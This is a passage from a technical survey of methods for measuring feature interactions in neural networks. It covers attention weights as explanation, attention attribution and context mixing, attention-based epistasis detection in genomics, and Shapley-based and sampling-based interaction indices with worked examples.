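With $n$ nodes and $T$ layers, there are up to $n^{T+1}$ walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) avoids scoring them all by keeping only the best partial walks at each layer. One of its algorithms finds the exact top walks between individual neurons, and another approximates the top walks between nodes. Both run in polynomial time, whereas earlier searches took exponential time.

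### Interactions between learned features

A signal can be split into parts that don't correspond to inputs, such as the features a crosscoder learns. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It uses the same features for many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how these features interact in a small language model trained on children's stories.

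The measure starts from an approximation. At each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers, it keeps only the dominant feature, the one with the largest absolute contribution $|c_i|$ to the neuron's input. Every other feature $j$ adds to a bound on the approximation's error, and this amount is its interaction with the dominant feature $i$:

$$I(i,j)=\frac{\|w_{\text{out}}\|}{N}\,|c_j|,$$

where $\|w_{\text{out}}\|$ is the size of the neuron's output weights and $N$ is a scaling factor for the layer.

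For two features, this is the neuron's importance times the smaller contribution, much like the formula in Neural Interaction Detection. It has a similar weakness, because it can give the same score whether or not the features interact. Suppose $\|w_{\text{out}}\|/N$ is 1 and the contributions to a ReLU neuron without a bias are 3 and 2. The score is 2, but the features do not interact at this point, since $\text{ReLU}(5)=\text{ReLU}(3)+\text{ReLU}(2)$. With contributions of 3 and $-2$, the score is still 2, but the features do interact, since the mixed difference is $-2$.

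The scores also depend on the dictionary, even when the language model stays the same. Adding a penalty on non-dominant contributions while training the crosscoder raised the dominant feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. In a comparison with Shapley-Taylor indices, which average mixed differences, the penalty also moved effects from pairs to single features.

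To look for larger groups, *Interactions between crosscoder features* averages each pair's non-zero scores over 10,000 tokens (words and word fragments). It then uses affinity propagation, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. One cluster contains 17 features for key objects in a sentence.

GPT-4o wrote short descriptions of the features and then used them to check the clusters. Given up to five descriptions from one cluster, it chose which of five other descriptions belonged with them. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The clusters therefore group features with related meanings, but features can have related meanings without interacting. The measure also covers only the feed-forward layers, because attention and layer normalisation would each need its own formula.

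## Attention weights as evidence of interaction

An attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens, and these weights might indicate which tokens interact. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues suggest in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* that attention weights could be used to explain how the parts of an input relate, although their own method uses mixed derivatives. Whether the weights can explain these relationships depends on where a network combines its tokens.

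### Where a transformer combines tokens

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three matrices of learned weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The new vector at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values:

$$h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The formula for $a_{ij}$ is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes each token's weights add up to 1. Token $i$ attends strongly to token $j$ if $a_{ij}$ is large.

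Interactions can arise in the softmax, because the weight on $v_j$ depends on $x_i$, on $x_j$ and, through the denominator, on every other token. Suppose one query attends to two tokens. A token that is present has a query-key score of $\ln 3$ and a value of 1, and an absent token has a score and value of 0. With one token present, the weights are $3/4$ and $1/4$, so the output is 0.75. With both present, the output is 1. The mixed difference is $1-0.75-0.75+0=-0.5$. The two tokens interact because the same softmax normalizes their weights, whether or not they attend to each other.

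Interactions can also arise in the nonlinear layers that follow attention. These layers act on each position separately, but the vector at each position already contains signals from several tokens.

### From strong attention to interaction

To conclude that tokens $i$ and $j$ interact because $i$ attends strongly to $j$, we need four assumptions:

1. Token $j$ supplies much of the new vector at position $i$.
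2. The vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ still represent the words at those positions.
3. The output depends on the new vector at position $i$.
4. The output depends on the two words non-additively.

Each of these conditions can fail. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of size 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of size 5. After a layer or two, the vector at each position also carries information about other words. Later layers may ignore a position. Even if the network meets the other three conditions, a large weight does not make the weighted sum non-additive.

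For example, if the query matrix is zero, every score is zero and each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of $1/n$. With a linear readout $u$, the output is

$$y = u\cdot\frac1n\sum_j v_j = \frac1n\sum_j u\cdot v_j.$$

If attention weights are always equal, the attention output is a sum of terms that each depend on one token, so every mixed difference is zero even though every weight is positive. The same is true of unequal weights that depend only on position. A token could therefore receive 99% of the attention without interacting with any other token.

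Two tokens can interact even when the attention between them is near zero. Suppose position 3 attends to two binary tokens with a weight of $1/2$ each, so that $h_3=(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(2h_3-1)$. This is AND, with a mixed difference of 1 at $(1,1)$. The output uses only position 3, so the attention between tokens 1 and 2 can be arbitrarily close to zero.

If we replace the ReLU layer with $2h_3$, the output becomes $x_1+x_2$ and the interaction disappears, but every attention weight stays the same. No rule that uses only the attention weights can distinguish these two networks. A single network could even compute both functions, as scores for two classes, with the same attention weights. Lerman and colleagues' method does not have this limitation because it takes derivatives of each output separately.

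### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of the published debate about attention concerns the simpler question of whether the weights show how much each word matters. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks for classifying texts, answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In these networks, an encoder turns each word into a vector, a single attention layer assigns one weight to each word rather than to each pair of words, and the output layer takes the weighted sum of the vectors as input.

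Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when they removed the word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 with an LSTM encoder that reads the text in both directions and about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word separately. The difference was larger when the task was to classify posts as being about hockey or baseball. The averages for the two classes were 0.08 and 0.13 with the LSTM, but 0.65 and 0.66 with the encoder that processes words separately.

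This experiment measures the importance of single words, but the difference between the encoders is relevant to interactions. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when computing gradients. With the separate-word encoder, the score before the final activation function is then a sum with one term per word, each multiplied by that word's attention weight, so some agreement between weights and gradients is built in. Attention therefore tracks importance best when the words cannot interact outside the attention weights. An LSTM's vectors "may encode arbitrary interactions between individual inputs", as Jain and Wallace put it, so the assumption that the vector at a position still represents the word there fails.

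Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. One network gave a negative review a score of 0.01 and put most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the weights affected positive predictions, probably because a few words are strong evidence of the disease.

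These results show that the output often depends little on the particular weights, but not whether the words interact. If the encoder has already combined "not" and "good" and written the result into several positions, attending to any of them gives a similar output, and the interaction exists whatever the weights are.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. On four datasets of reviews and questions, removing the highest weight changed the prediction more often than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the prediction.

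They then removed attention weights one at a time until the prediction changed, ranking them either by size or by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Predictions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, and after fewer still without an encoder. In networks without an encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

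Of the tests in the dispute, these removals of sets come closest to measuring interactions. Suppose either of two sentences is enough to identify a text's topic. Removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it. This is the pattern of logical OR, which has a mixed difference of $-1$ when both sentences are present. However, an additive score with a cut-off can produce the same pattern. If the network predicts "sports" whenever $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 0.5, changing its prediction at $(1,1)$ also takes two removals. To tell the two cases apart, we would need the scores themselves, with each sentence removed alone and with both removed.

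### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. The parameters that produce attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model, so weights chosen separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

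To check how much attention weights normally vary, they trained the same network from eight random starting points. The weights were similar each time on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied widely for negative cases in the diabetes data, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same kind of training failed to produce different weights for question answering and sentence inference, so this evidence against attention applies mainly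 to classification.

Two other experiments limited how the network could combine words. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights. The second replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and combined that network's outputs using weights from various sources. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. In the Anemia task, the classifier distinguishes chronic from acute anemia in discharge summaries.

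| Encoder | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words | from the LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words | learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words | from the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

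Wiegreffe and Pinter use the table to argue that trained attention weights are meaningful. Weights from the original LSTM network helped the separate-word network on every dataset, while weights from the imitating network made it much worse on SST and IMDb. This is good evidence that the original weights contain information about which words matter.

For texts of a given length, the network in the row with separate words and equal weights computes its score before the final activation function as a sum of one term per word, so it is the additive construction with a trained readout. It comes within 0.02 of the full network on SST and within 0.04 on IMDb. These two tasks therefore need few interactions, which makes them poor tests of whether attention reveals interactions. On the diabetes data the gap is far larger, but most of it closes when the separate-word network receives the LSTM's attention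 weights. Those weights might carry interactions, since the LSTM computes them from the whole text, or they might emphasise a few informative words in summaries that average nearly 2,000 words.

None of these experiments computed a mixed difference between two words, and more recent work still tests attention as a measure of importance. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) evaluates a model's attention to the sentences of a legal case by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction changes. The same procedure could test whether two sentences interact by removing them together and then each one alone.

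### Corrections to raw attention weights

Several methods try to fix the problems with raw weights. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions two from 2020. Kobayashi and colleagues account for the size of the vector each weight multiplies, so that a large weight on a tiny vector no longer looks important. Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the layer's output. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output.

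Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, address the assumption that the output depends on what a position receives. They treat the output $F$ as a function of a layer's attention weights $A$ and apply Integrated Gradients to them, starting from zero attention:

$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A weight scores highly if it is large and the output is sensitive to it. In practice, Hao and colleagues replace the integral with an average over 20 points.

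In one example, BERT classifies two sentences as contradictory. The separator token between them receives a lot of attention but has low attribution scores. The highest scores connect "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in the other.

They also tested the scores by removing attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own set of weights. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while choosing heads by average attention had a weaker effect. When they kept only the top 10% of heads by attribution, BERT was still about 60% accurate on MNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, compared with about 40% when a rival gradient method chose the heads. The scores are therefore much better than raw weights at identifying the connections that the output depends on.

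Hao and colleagues describe the scores as interactions between words, but a connection can matter without being part of an interaction. The two networks from the earlier example show this at the input $(1,1)$:

| Output | Mixed difference of tokens 1 and 2 | Attention from position 3 to each token | Attribution score of each connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2h_3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(2h_3-1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

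The additive network gets higher scores because its output is larger and the scores add up to the output. In the AND network, the gradient is zero until the attention weights reach half their final size, which halves the scores. The direct connection between tokens 1 and 2 scores zero in both networks.

Testing connections in pairs does give the right answer here. With both connections, with each one alone and with neither, the AND network outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its mixed difference is 1. The additive network outputs 2, 1, 1 and 0, so its mixed difference is 0. Testing every pair in a transformer would take far more computation, since a text of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ connections in each head. Setting weights to zero is also artificial, because softmax weights always add up to 1.

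Hao and colleagues link the highest-scoring connections from different layers into trees that show how signals reach the output. In the tree for one pair of sentences, where one follows from the other, "supplement" in one sentence collects signals from "add something extra" in the other. They also extract high-scoring word patterns and insert them into new examples. One pattern lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI's entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%, though such a drop could also come from separate effects of the pattern's words rather than an interaction between them.

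Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures context mixing, meaning how much information a token's vector takes from the tokens around it. It covers a whole transformer layer, including the nonlinear part. The method sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged and runs the layer again. Token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors at position $i$, which measures the change in direction.

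Mixing can also be additive. Suppose the output vector at a position is $(x_1,x_2)$, with both tokens equal to 1. Setting the first token's value to zero changes the vector from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$, a cosine distance of about 0.29, although the tokens do not interact. Value Zeroing and self-attention attribution both measure a token's contribution better than raw weights do, but neither tests for non-additivity.

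Interaction measures that do not use attention weights can be applied to the same networks. Janizek and colleagues applied one such measure, Integrated Hessians, to DistilBERT and found that in the phrase "painfully funny", "painfully" had a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny".

### Attention in genomics

Genomics researchers use attention to find features that act together. SATORI, which Ullah and Ben-Hur published in 2021, looks for transcription factors that cooperate to control genes. In its network, convolutional layers detect motifs in a DNA sequence and an attention layer relates different positions. SATORI then looks for pairs of motifs with unusually high attention between them compared with background sequences.

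Ullah and Ben-Hur compared SATORI with Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which mutate one position and recompute the attributions of the others. They reported that SATORI found more experimentally verified pairs of factors than existing methods, without the extra computation that mutations require. This supports using attention to suggest pairs for further study, but it does not show that the network combines each pair non-additively, since it might also attend to motifs that often occur together.

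*Distributed transformer for high order epistasis detection in large-scale datasets* (Graça, Nobre and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to search for epistasis, the interaction of genetic variants. The network takes a person's variants, which are single-letter differences in DNA called SNPs, and predicts whether the person has a disease. Its attention layer has one query, which represents the disease label, and a key for each SNP. Graça and colleagues reason that interacting SNPs should have large query-key products and therefore high attention scores.

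Attention scores are especially weak evidence of interaction here because the query compares each SNP with the label, not with other SNPs. A SNP that affects the disease entirely on its own could also get a high score. Graça and colleagues therefore use the scores to shortlist SNPs, and propose searching the shortlist exhaustively for interacting combinations. With 1,000 SNPs, a 5% shortlist reduces the number of pairs to check from 499,500 to 1,225.

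They make two changes to an earlier transformer that used attention alone. To reduce competition from irrelevant SNPs, they divide the SNPs into six groups, compute attention separately for every pair of groups and add up each SNP's scores. They also compute a gradient for each SNP, scale the gradients and attention scores to between 0 and 1, and add the two.

For their main test, they simulated datasets with 1,000 SNPs, 800 people with a disease and 800 without. In each dataset, two to eight SNPs interacted according to one of four models of disease risk, though the multiplicative model had at most five interacting SNPs. A method succeeded on a dataset if it ranked all the interacting SNPs in its top 5%. The table gives the average success rates.

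| Risk model | Attention plus gradients | Best rival | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.6% | 58% | earlier transformer, attention only |
| Multiplicative | 74.8% | 43.7% | earlier transformer, attention only |
| Threshold | 63.5% | 39.1% | convolutional network with gradients |
| XOR | 43.4% | 9.6% | feed-forward network with relevance propagation |

The new method is clearly better at building a shortlist of SNPs, but the comparison with the earlier transformer does not show how much of the benefit comes from the gradients and how much from the groups. The test also does not assess which SNPs on the list interact with each other.

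The results for XOR suggest that the scores depend partly on main effects. Take the XOR of two independent binary features that each equal 1 with probability $p$. Changing one feature from 0 to 1 changes the expected output by $1-2p$, so each feature's main effect falls from 0.8 at $p=0.1$ to zero at $p=0.5$. Graça and colleagues found that their method did worse on XOR when the rarer version of each SNP was more common. Real SNPs have three possible genotypes, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but we would expect this pattern from a method that finds interacting SNPs through their separate effects. The method also failed more often when genetic factors explained only 1% of the disease risk, probably because 1,600 people provide too little data.

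Graça and colleagues took the top 1,000 SNPs from each chromosome in real data for three diseases and looked for genes that earlier studies had linked to each disease. For coronary artery disease, the lists included SNPs in SMAD3 and in COL4A1 and COL4A2, genes with a reported epistatic effect, while the competing methods each missed at least one gene in every reported interaction. But a gene with many SNPs could easily appear in such long lists by chance. On chromosome 15, which contains SMAD3, the top 1,000 are about 7% of the 14,356 SNPs in the data.

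## Interaction measures that use only inputs and outputs

Computing a mixed difference requires only four outputs from a model run on chosen inputs. The difference depends on the context, meaning which other features are present. Most model-agnostic measures average mixed differences across contexts, and they disagree because they use different contexts or weight them differently.

### The H-statistic

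A model's partial dependence on some features is its average output when those features stay fixed and the others take their values from the rows of a dataset. Friedman and Popescu used it to define the H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). Let $F_j$, $F_k$ and $F_{jk}$ be the partial dependence on feature $j$, on feature $k$ and on both, each shifted to have a mean of zero. If the two features do not interact, $F_{jk}=F_j+F_k$. The H-statistic measures the departure from this equation over $N$ data points:

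$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-F_j(x_{ij})-F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}.$$

When the features are independent, the expression in square brackets is the pair's mixed difference with every other feature absent and draws from the data as the baseline. The H-statistic therefore uses a single context. It is a global measure because it averages over the dataset.

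The denominator makes $H^2$ a share of the pair's joint variation, so a negligible interaction can get a high score. In the function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2+0.001\,x_3x_4$, with independent inputs uniform between $-1$ and $1$, $H^2$ is $1/7$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ because their main effects account for the other six-sevenths. It is 1 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, although their term barely changes the output.

This may explain why the H-statistic failed in a test that *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports. In a tree-based model trained on simulated data, the statistic missed the true interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and gave its highest scores to two pairs of variables that had no effect on the simulated outcome. Friedman and Popescu recommend testing only variables that matter to the model. They also suggest dividing by the variation of the whole output when the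 aim is to find influential interactions. In the example above, that change lowers the score of $x_3$ and $x_4$ to about $10^{-7}$.

Noise in the training data can also create weak interactions in a model. To find out how large $H$ gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the data points, and add them back to its predictions. This gives artificial datasets without interactions. They then train the full model on each dataset and compute $H$ again. This calibration requires the training data and procedure as well as the trained model's outputs.

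They tested the method on 5,000 simulated data points with 100 variables, of which only eight affected the outcome. The true function had a three-way interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and a pairwise interaction between $x_4$ and $x_5$. After subtracting the average of ten calibration runs, they found both interactions and no evidence that $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ interacted with anything. To identify the three-way interaction, they used a version of $H$ that subtracts the effects of all pairs and single features from the partial dependence on three features.

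The pairwise version of $H$ can miss interactions that appear only when a third feature is fixed. In three-way XOR with fair coin flips as inputs, the partial dependence on any pair is constant, so the pairwise $H^2$ is $0/0$, while the three-way version gives 1. Computing $H$ also takes many model evaluations. The partial dependence on a pair at $N$ data points requires $N^2$ of them, or a million for 1,000 points.

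### Averages over every context

Game theorists had already studied how to average over all contexts. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens treat $v(S)$ as the worth of a coalition $S$ of players, and start from three requirements. The scores must be linear in $v$, a player who always adds the same amount must not interact with anyone, and renaming the players must not change the scores. They prove that the interaction score of a set $S$ among $n$ players must then have the form

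$$I(S)=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}p(|C|)\,\Delta_S(C),\qquad \Delta_S(C)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(C\cup L),$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. For a pair, $\Delta_S(C)$ is the mixed difference in context $C$. The three requirements leave only the weights $p$ open, and these depend only on the sizes of $S$ and $C$ and on the number of players.

The **Shapley interaction index** uses the weights

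$$p(|C|)=\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}.$$

For a pair, every context size from 0 to $n-2$ gets the same total weight, split equally among the contexts of that size. The Shapley value, the standard score for a single feature, averages the change in output from adding that feature to each context. A recursive requirement based on this score makes the index unique. The interaction of $i$ and $j$ must equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always absent.

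Suppose we add the word "actually" to "not bad", with these invented scores:

| Words present | Score without "actually" | Score with "actually" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 | 3 |

The mixed difference of "not" and "bad" is still 4 without "actually", but it rises to $3+1+2+0=6$ when "actually" is present. With three features, the Shapley interaction index weights these two contexts equally, so the index is the average of the two differences, 5.

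The Shapley interaction index lacks completeness. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal addressed this in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). The user first chooses a maximum order $k$, and the index of a set $S$ is then

$$\text{ST}(S)=\begin{cases}\Delta_S(\emptyset) & |S|<k,\\[2mm] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S(C)}{\binom{n-1}{|C|}} & |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

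Sets below the maximum order receive only their pure interaction or main effect, while sets of the maximum order also receive a share of all larger interactions. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series whose last term is a remainder covering everything the earlier terms leave out.

For pairs ($k=2$), we can also get the weights by putting the features in a random order and taking the mixed difference in the context of the features that come before both members of the pair. Small contexts therefore get more weight. The Shapley-Taylor index is the only index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness, the rule for features that do not interact, and interaction distribution, which assigns an effect of more than $k$ features only to sets of exactly $k$ features.

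Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar take a different approach in *Faith-Shap* (2022). They choose the scores $\phi_T$, for sets of up to $k$ features, that best reproduce the model's outputs when we add them up. Taking $v(\emptyset)=0$, the scores minimise

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;1\le|T|\le k}\phi_T\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and must match the output exactly when all features are present. Among all scores that come from a weighted fit of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and the rule for non-interacting features. The scores of the largest sets are again weighted averages of mixed differences. For pairs with $k=2$, the weight of a context is $6(|C|+1)!\,(n-|C|-1)!/(n+1)!$.

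The table shows how each measure divides its weight among a pair's possible contexts when there are two other features. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens also cover, gives every context the same weight.

| Measure of a pair | Neither other feature present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley-Taylor, $k=2$ | 50% | 33% | 17% |
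| Shapley interaction index | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Faith-Shap, $k=2$ | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 25% | 50% | 25% |

For "actually not bad", the three Shapley-based indices give these scores:

| Words | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, $k=2$ | Faith-Shap, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 5 | 4.67 | 5 |
| "not", "actually" | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "bad", "actually" | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
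| "not" | 1.67 | −1 | −1.33 |
| "bad" | 0.67 | −2 | −2.33 |
| "actually" | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores each add up to the output, 3, so both measures are complete. The single-word scores in the first column are Shapley values, which already add up to 3 without the pairs.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores also depend on the maximum order $k$. With $k=3$, both methods return pure interactions in this example, so the score of "not" and "bad" becomes 4 and the score of all three words together is 2. The Shapley interaction index of the pair is 5 for any $k$.

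### Archipelago

Archipelago, the method by Tsang and colleagues, checks each pair in only two contexts, with all other features present and with all of them absent. Its detection step, ArchDetect, uses this formula:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(N\setminus\{i,j\})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $h_i$ is the distance between feature $i$ and its baseline value. For text and images, Tsang and colleagues set it to 1. In "actually not bad", the score of "not" and "bad" is then $(6^2+4^2)/2=26$. Because the mixed differences are squared, the score is not on the same scale as the output and loses the sign of the interaction. Squaring also prevents mixed differences from cancelling across contexts. If a pair's mixed difference were 4 in one context and $-4$ in the other, the Shapley interaction index would be 0 and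 ArchDetect would give 16.

Many pairs share the same evaluations, so checking every pair among $n$ features takes $n^2+n+2$ evaluations. With 20 features, that is 422 instead of the 1,048,576 needed to cover all contexts.

The context with everything present can reveal interactions among several features. For example, an image classifier may recognise a cat only when the ears, nose and fur are all present. The context with everything absent is the one Archipelago later uses for attribution. Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction of more than three features requires some of them to be present and others absent. They consider this assumption reasonable when the baseline is a meaningless token.

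The assumption fails for $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$ at $(1,1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. ArchDetect finds the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. It gives a score of zero to the pair $\{1,3\}$, because $x_1$ and $x_3$ interact only when $x_2$ is present and $x_4$ is absent. The method therefore reports two separate interactions, although the function has one interaction of order four.

Next, Archipelago merges pairs that share a feature until all the sets are disjoint. A higher-order interaction ends up inside one set because all its pairs interact. But merging can join features that have no higher-order interaction, as in $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, where the two pairs become $\{1,2,3\}$. To keep the sets small, Tsang and colleagues merge only the highest-scoring pairs, using the top three for their text examples and the top five for chest X-rays. Each feature outside these pairs forms its own set.

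The attribution step, ArchAttribute, gives each set $I$ its group total, $v(I)-v(\emptyset)$. These scores are complete if the sets contain every interaction, but a strict cut-off can make them incomplete. In "actually not bad", ArchDetect gives the two pairs that contain "actually" a score of 2 each. If we keep only the strongest pair, "not bad" gets an attribution of 1 and "actually" gets 0, so the attributions add up to 1 although the output is 3. If we keep all the pairs, the whole phrase becomes one set with an attribution of 3.

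Janizek and colleagues object that ArchAttribute measures a group total, not an interaction. They are right, because even the two features of $x_1+x_2$, which do not interact, can have a large group total. A high ArchAttribute score is therefore not evidence of a strong interaction. The group total is still useful for showing how much a phrase contributes to the prediction, while the mixed difference shows how much the words' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

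### Sampling and regression

Since an exact average over every context takes $2^n$ evaluations, about a billion for 30 features, approximations work within a fixed budget of evaluations.

The simplest approach samples contexts separately for each pair, but each evaluation then helps estimate only a few scores. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) can use every evaluation for every score because each index is a weighted sum of the outputs $v(T)$ over all sets $T$. It samples some of these sets, multiplies each output by its weight in the index, divides by the probability of sampling that set, and averages the results.

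The drawback is noise, which depends on the size of the outputs even when the interactions are small. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues bound the variance for the Shapley interaction index when all set sizes are equally likely. With $n$ features and $m$ samples, the bound is proportional to $n^{k-1}/m$ for interactions of order $k\ge2$. If the number of features doubles, keeping the bound constant takes twice as many samples for pairs and four times as many for triples.

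Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ fit scores to the sampled outputs, much as in the definition of Faith-Shap. They are more accurate than SHAP-IQ when there are enough sampled outputs, but the number of terms to fit grows quickly. With 100 features, there are 5,050 terms for single features and pairs, and 166,750 with triples included.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) uses regression with interaction terms to better estimate single-feature Shapley values. When it includes all terms up to order $k$, it estimates the Faith-Shap scores of that order. It then splits each interaction's score equally among the features in it and adds each share to that feature's own score. For "not" in the example, this gives $-1.33+5/2+1/2=1.67$, the Shapley value in the table.

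PolySHAP also explains why a common sampling trick makes KernelSHAP, the standard regression method for Shapley values, much more accurate. KernelSHAP fits only one term per feature. The trick is to evaluate each sampled set of features together with its complement, the set of all other features. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that, given enough samples, this paired version returns exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features. With paired sampling, adding interaction terms therefore improves the Shapley values only once the terms include triples.

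The PolySHAP experiments covered 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and used at most 20,000 evaluations. With paired sampling, adding terms for triples of features consistently lowered the error compared with KernelSHAP, and including all triples gave the best results on several of the smaller problems. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a few triples and the improvement was modest. At 101 features, a full regression up to order three has 171,801 terms, more than eight times the largest budget. The experiments measured errors in the Shapley values, so they do not establish how accurate the fitted interactions are.

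### Sparse recovery and proxy models

We can also write each of the $2^n$ outputs as a weighted sum of $2^n$ coefficients, one for each set of features. The coefficients can be pure interactions, whose weights are products of 1s and 0s, or Fourier coefficients, whose weights are products of $+1$s and $-1$s. If only a few coefficients are large, we may be able to find them with far fewer than $2^n$ evaluations.

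SPEX, which Kang and colleagues published in 2025, uses this kind of sparsity to find interactions in the inputs of language models. Its successor, ProxySPEX, trains a tree-based model to predict the language model's output from which parts of the input are present. It then reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees. According to Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, ProxySPEX outperforms KernelSHAP when the budget is below five evaluations per feature, but the two methods perform about equally well with larger budgets.

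Thies and colleagues designed ProxySHAP to remove two limitations of ProxySPEX. The computation needed to read the coefficients grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so ProxySPEX has to discard some coefficients. ProxySPEX also explains the trees rather than the original model, so any error in the trees carries over to the interaction scores.

ProxySHAP trains trees in the same way but computes their interactions directly. A prediction from a tree is the value at one of its leaves, and an input reaches a leaf only if certain features are present and others are absent. This gives a simple formula for each leaf's contribution to an interaction, and adding up the leaves gives the exact score for the tree. ProxySHAP can then correct for errors in the trees. Since the indices are linear,

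$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the output of the trees. The trees give $I(\hat v)$ exactly, and the sampling method from SHAP-IQ estimates $I(v-\hat v)$ from the evaluations already made.

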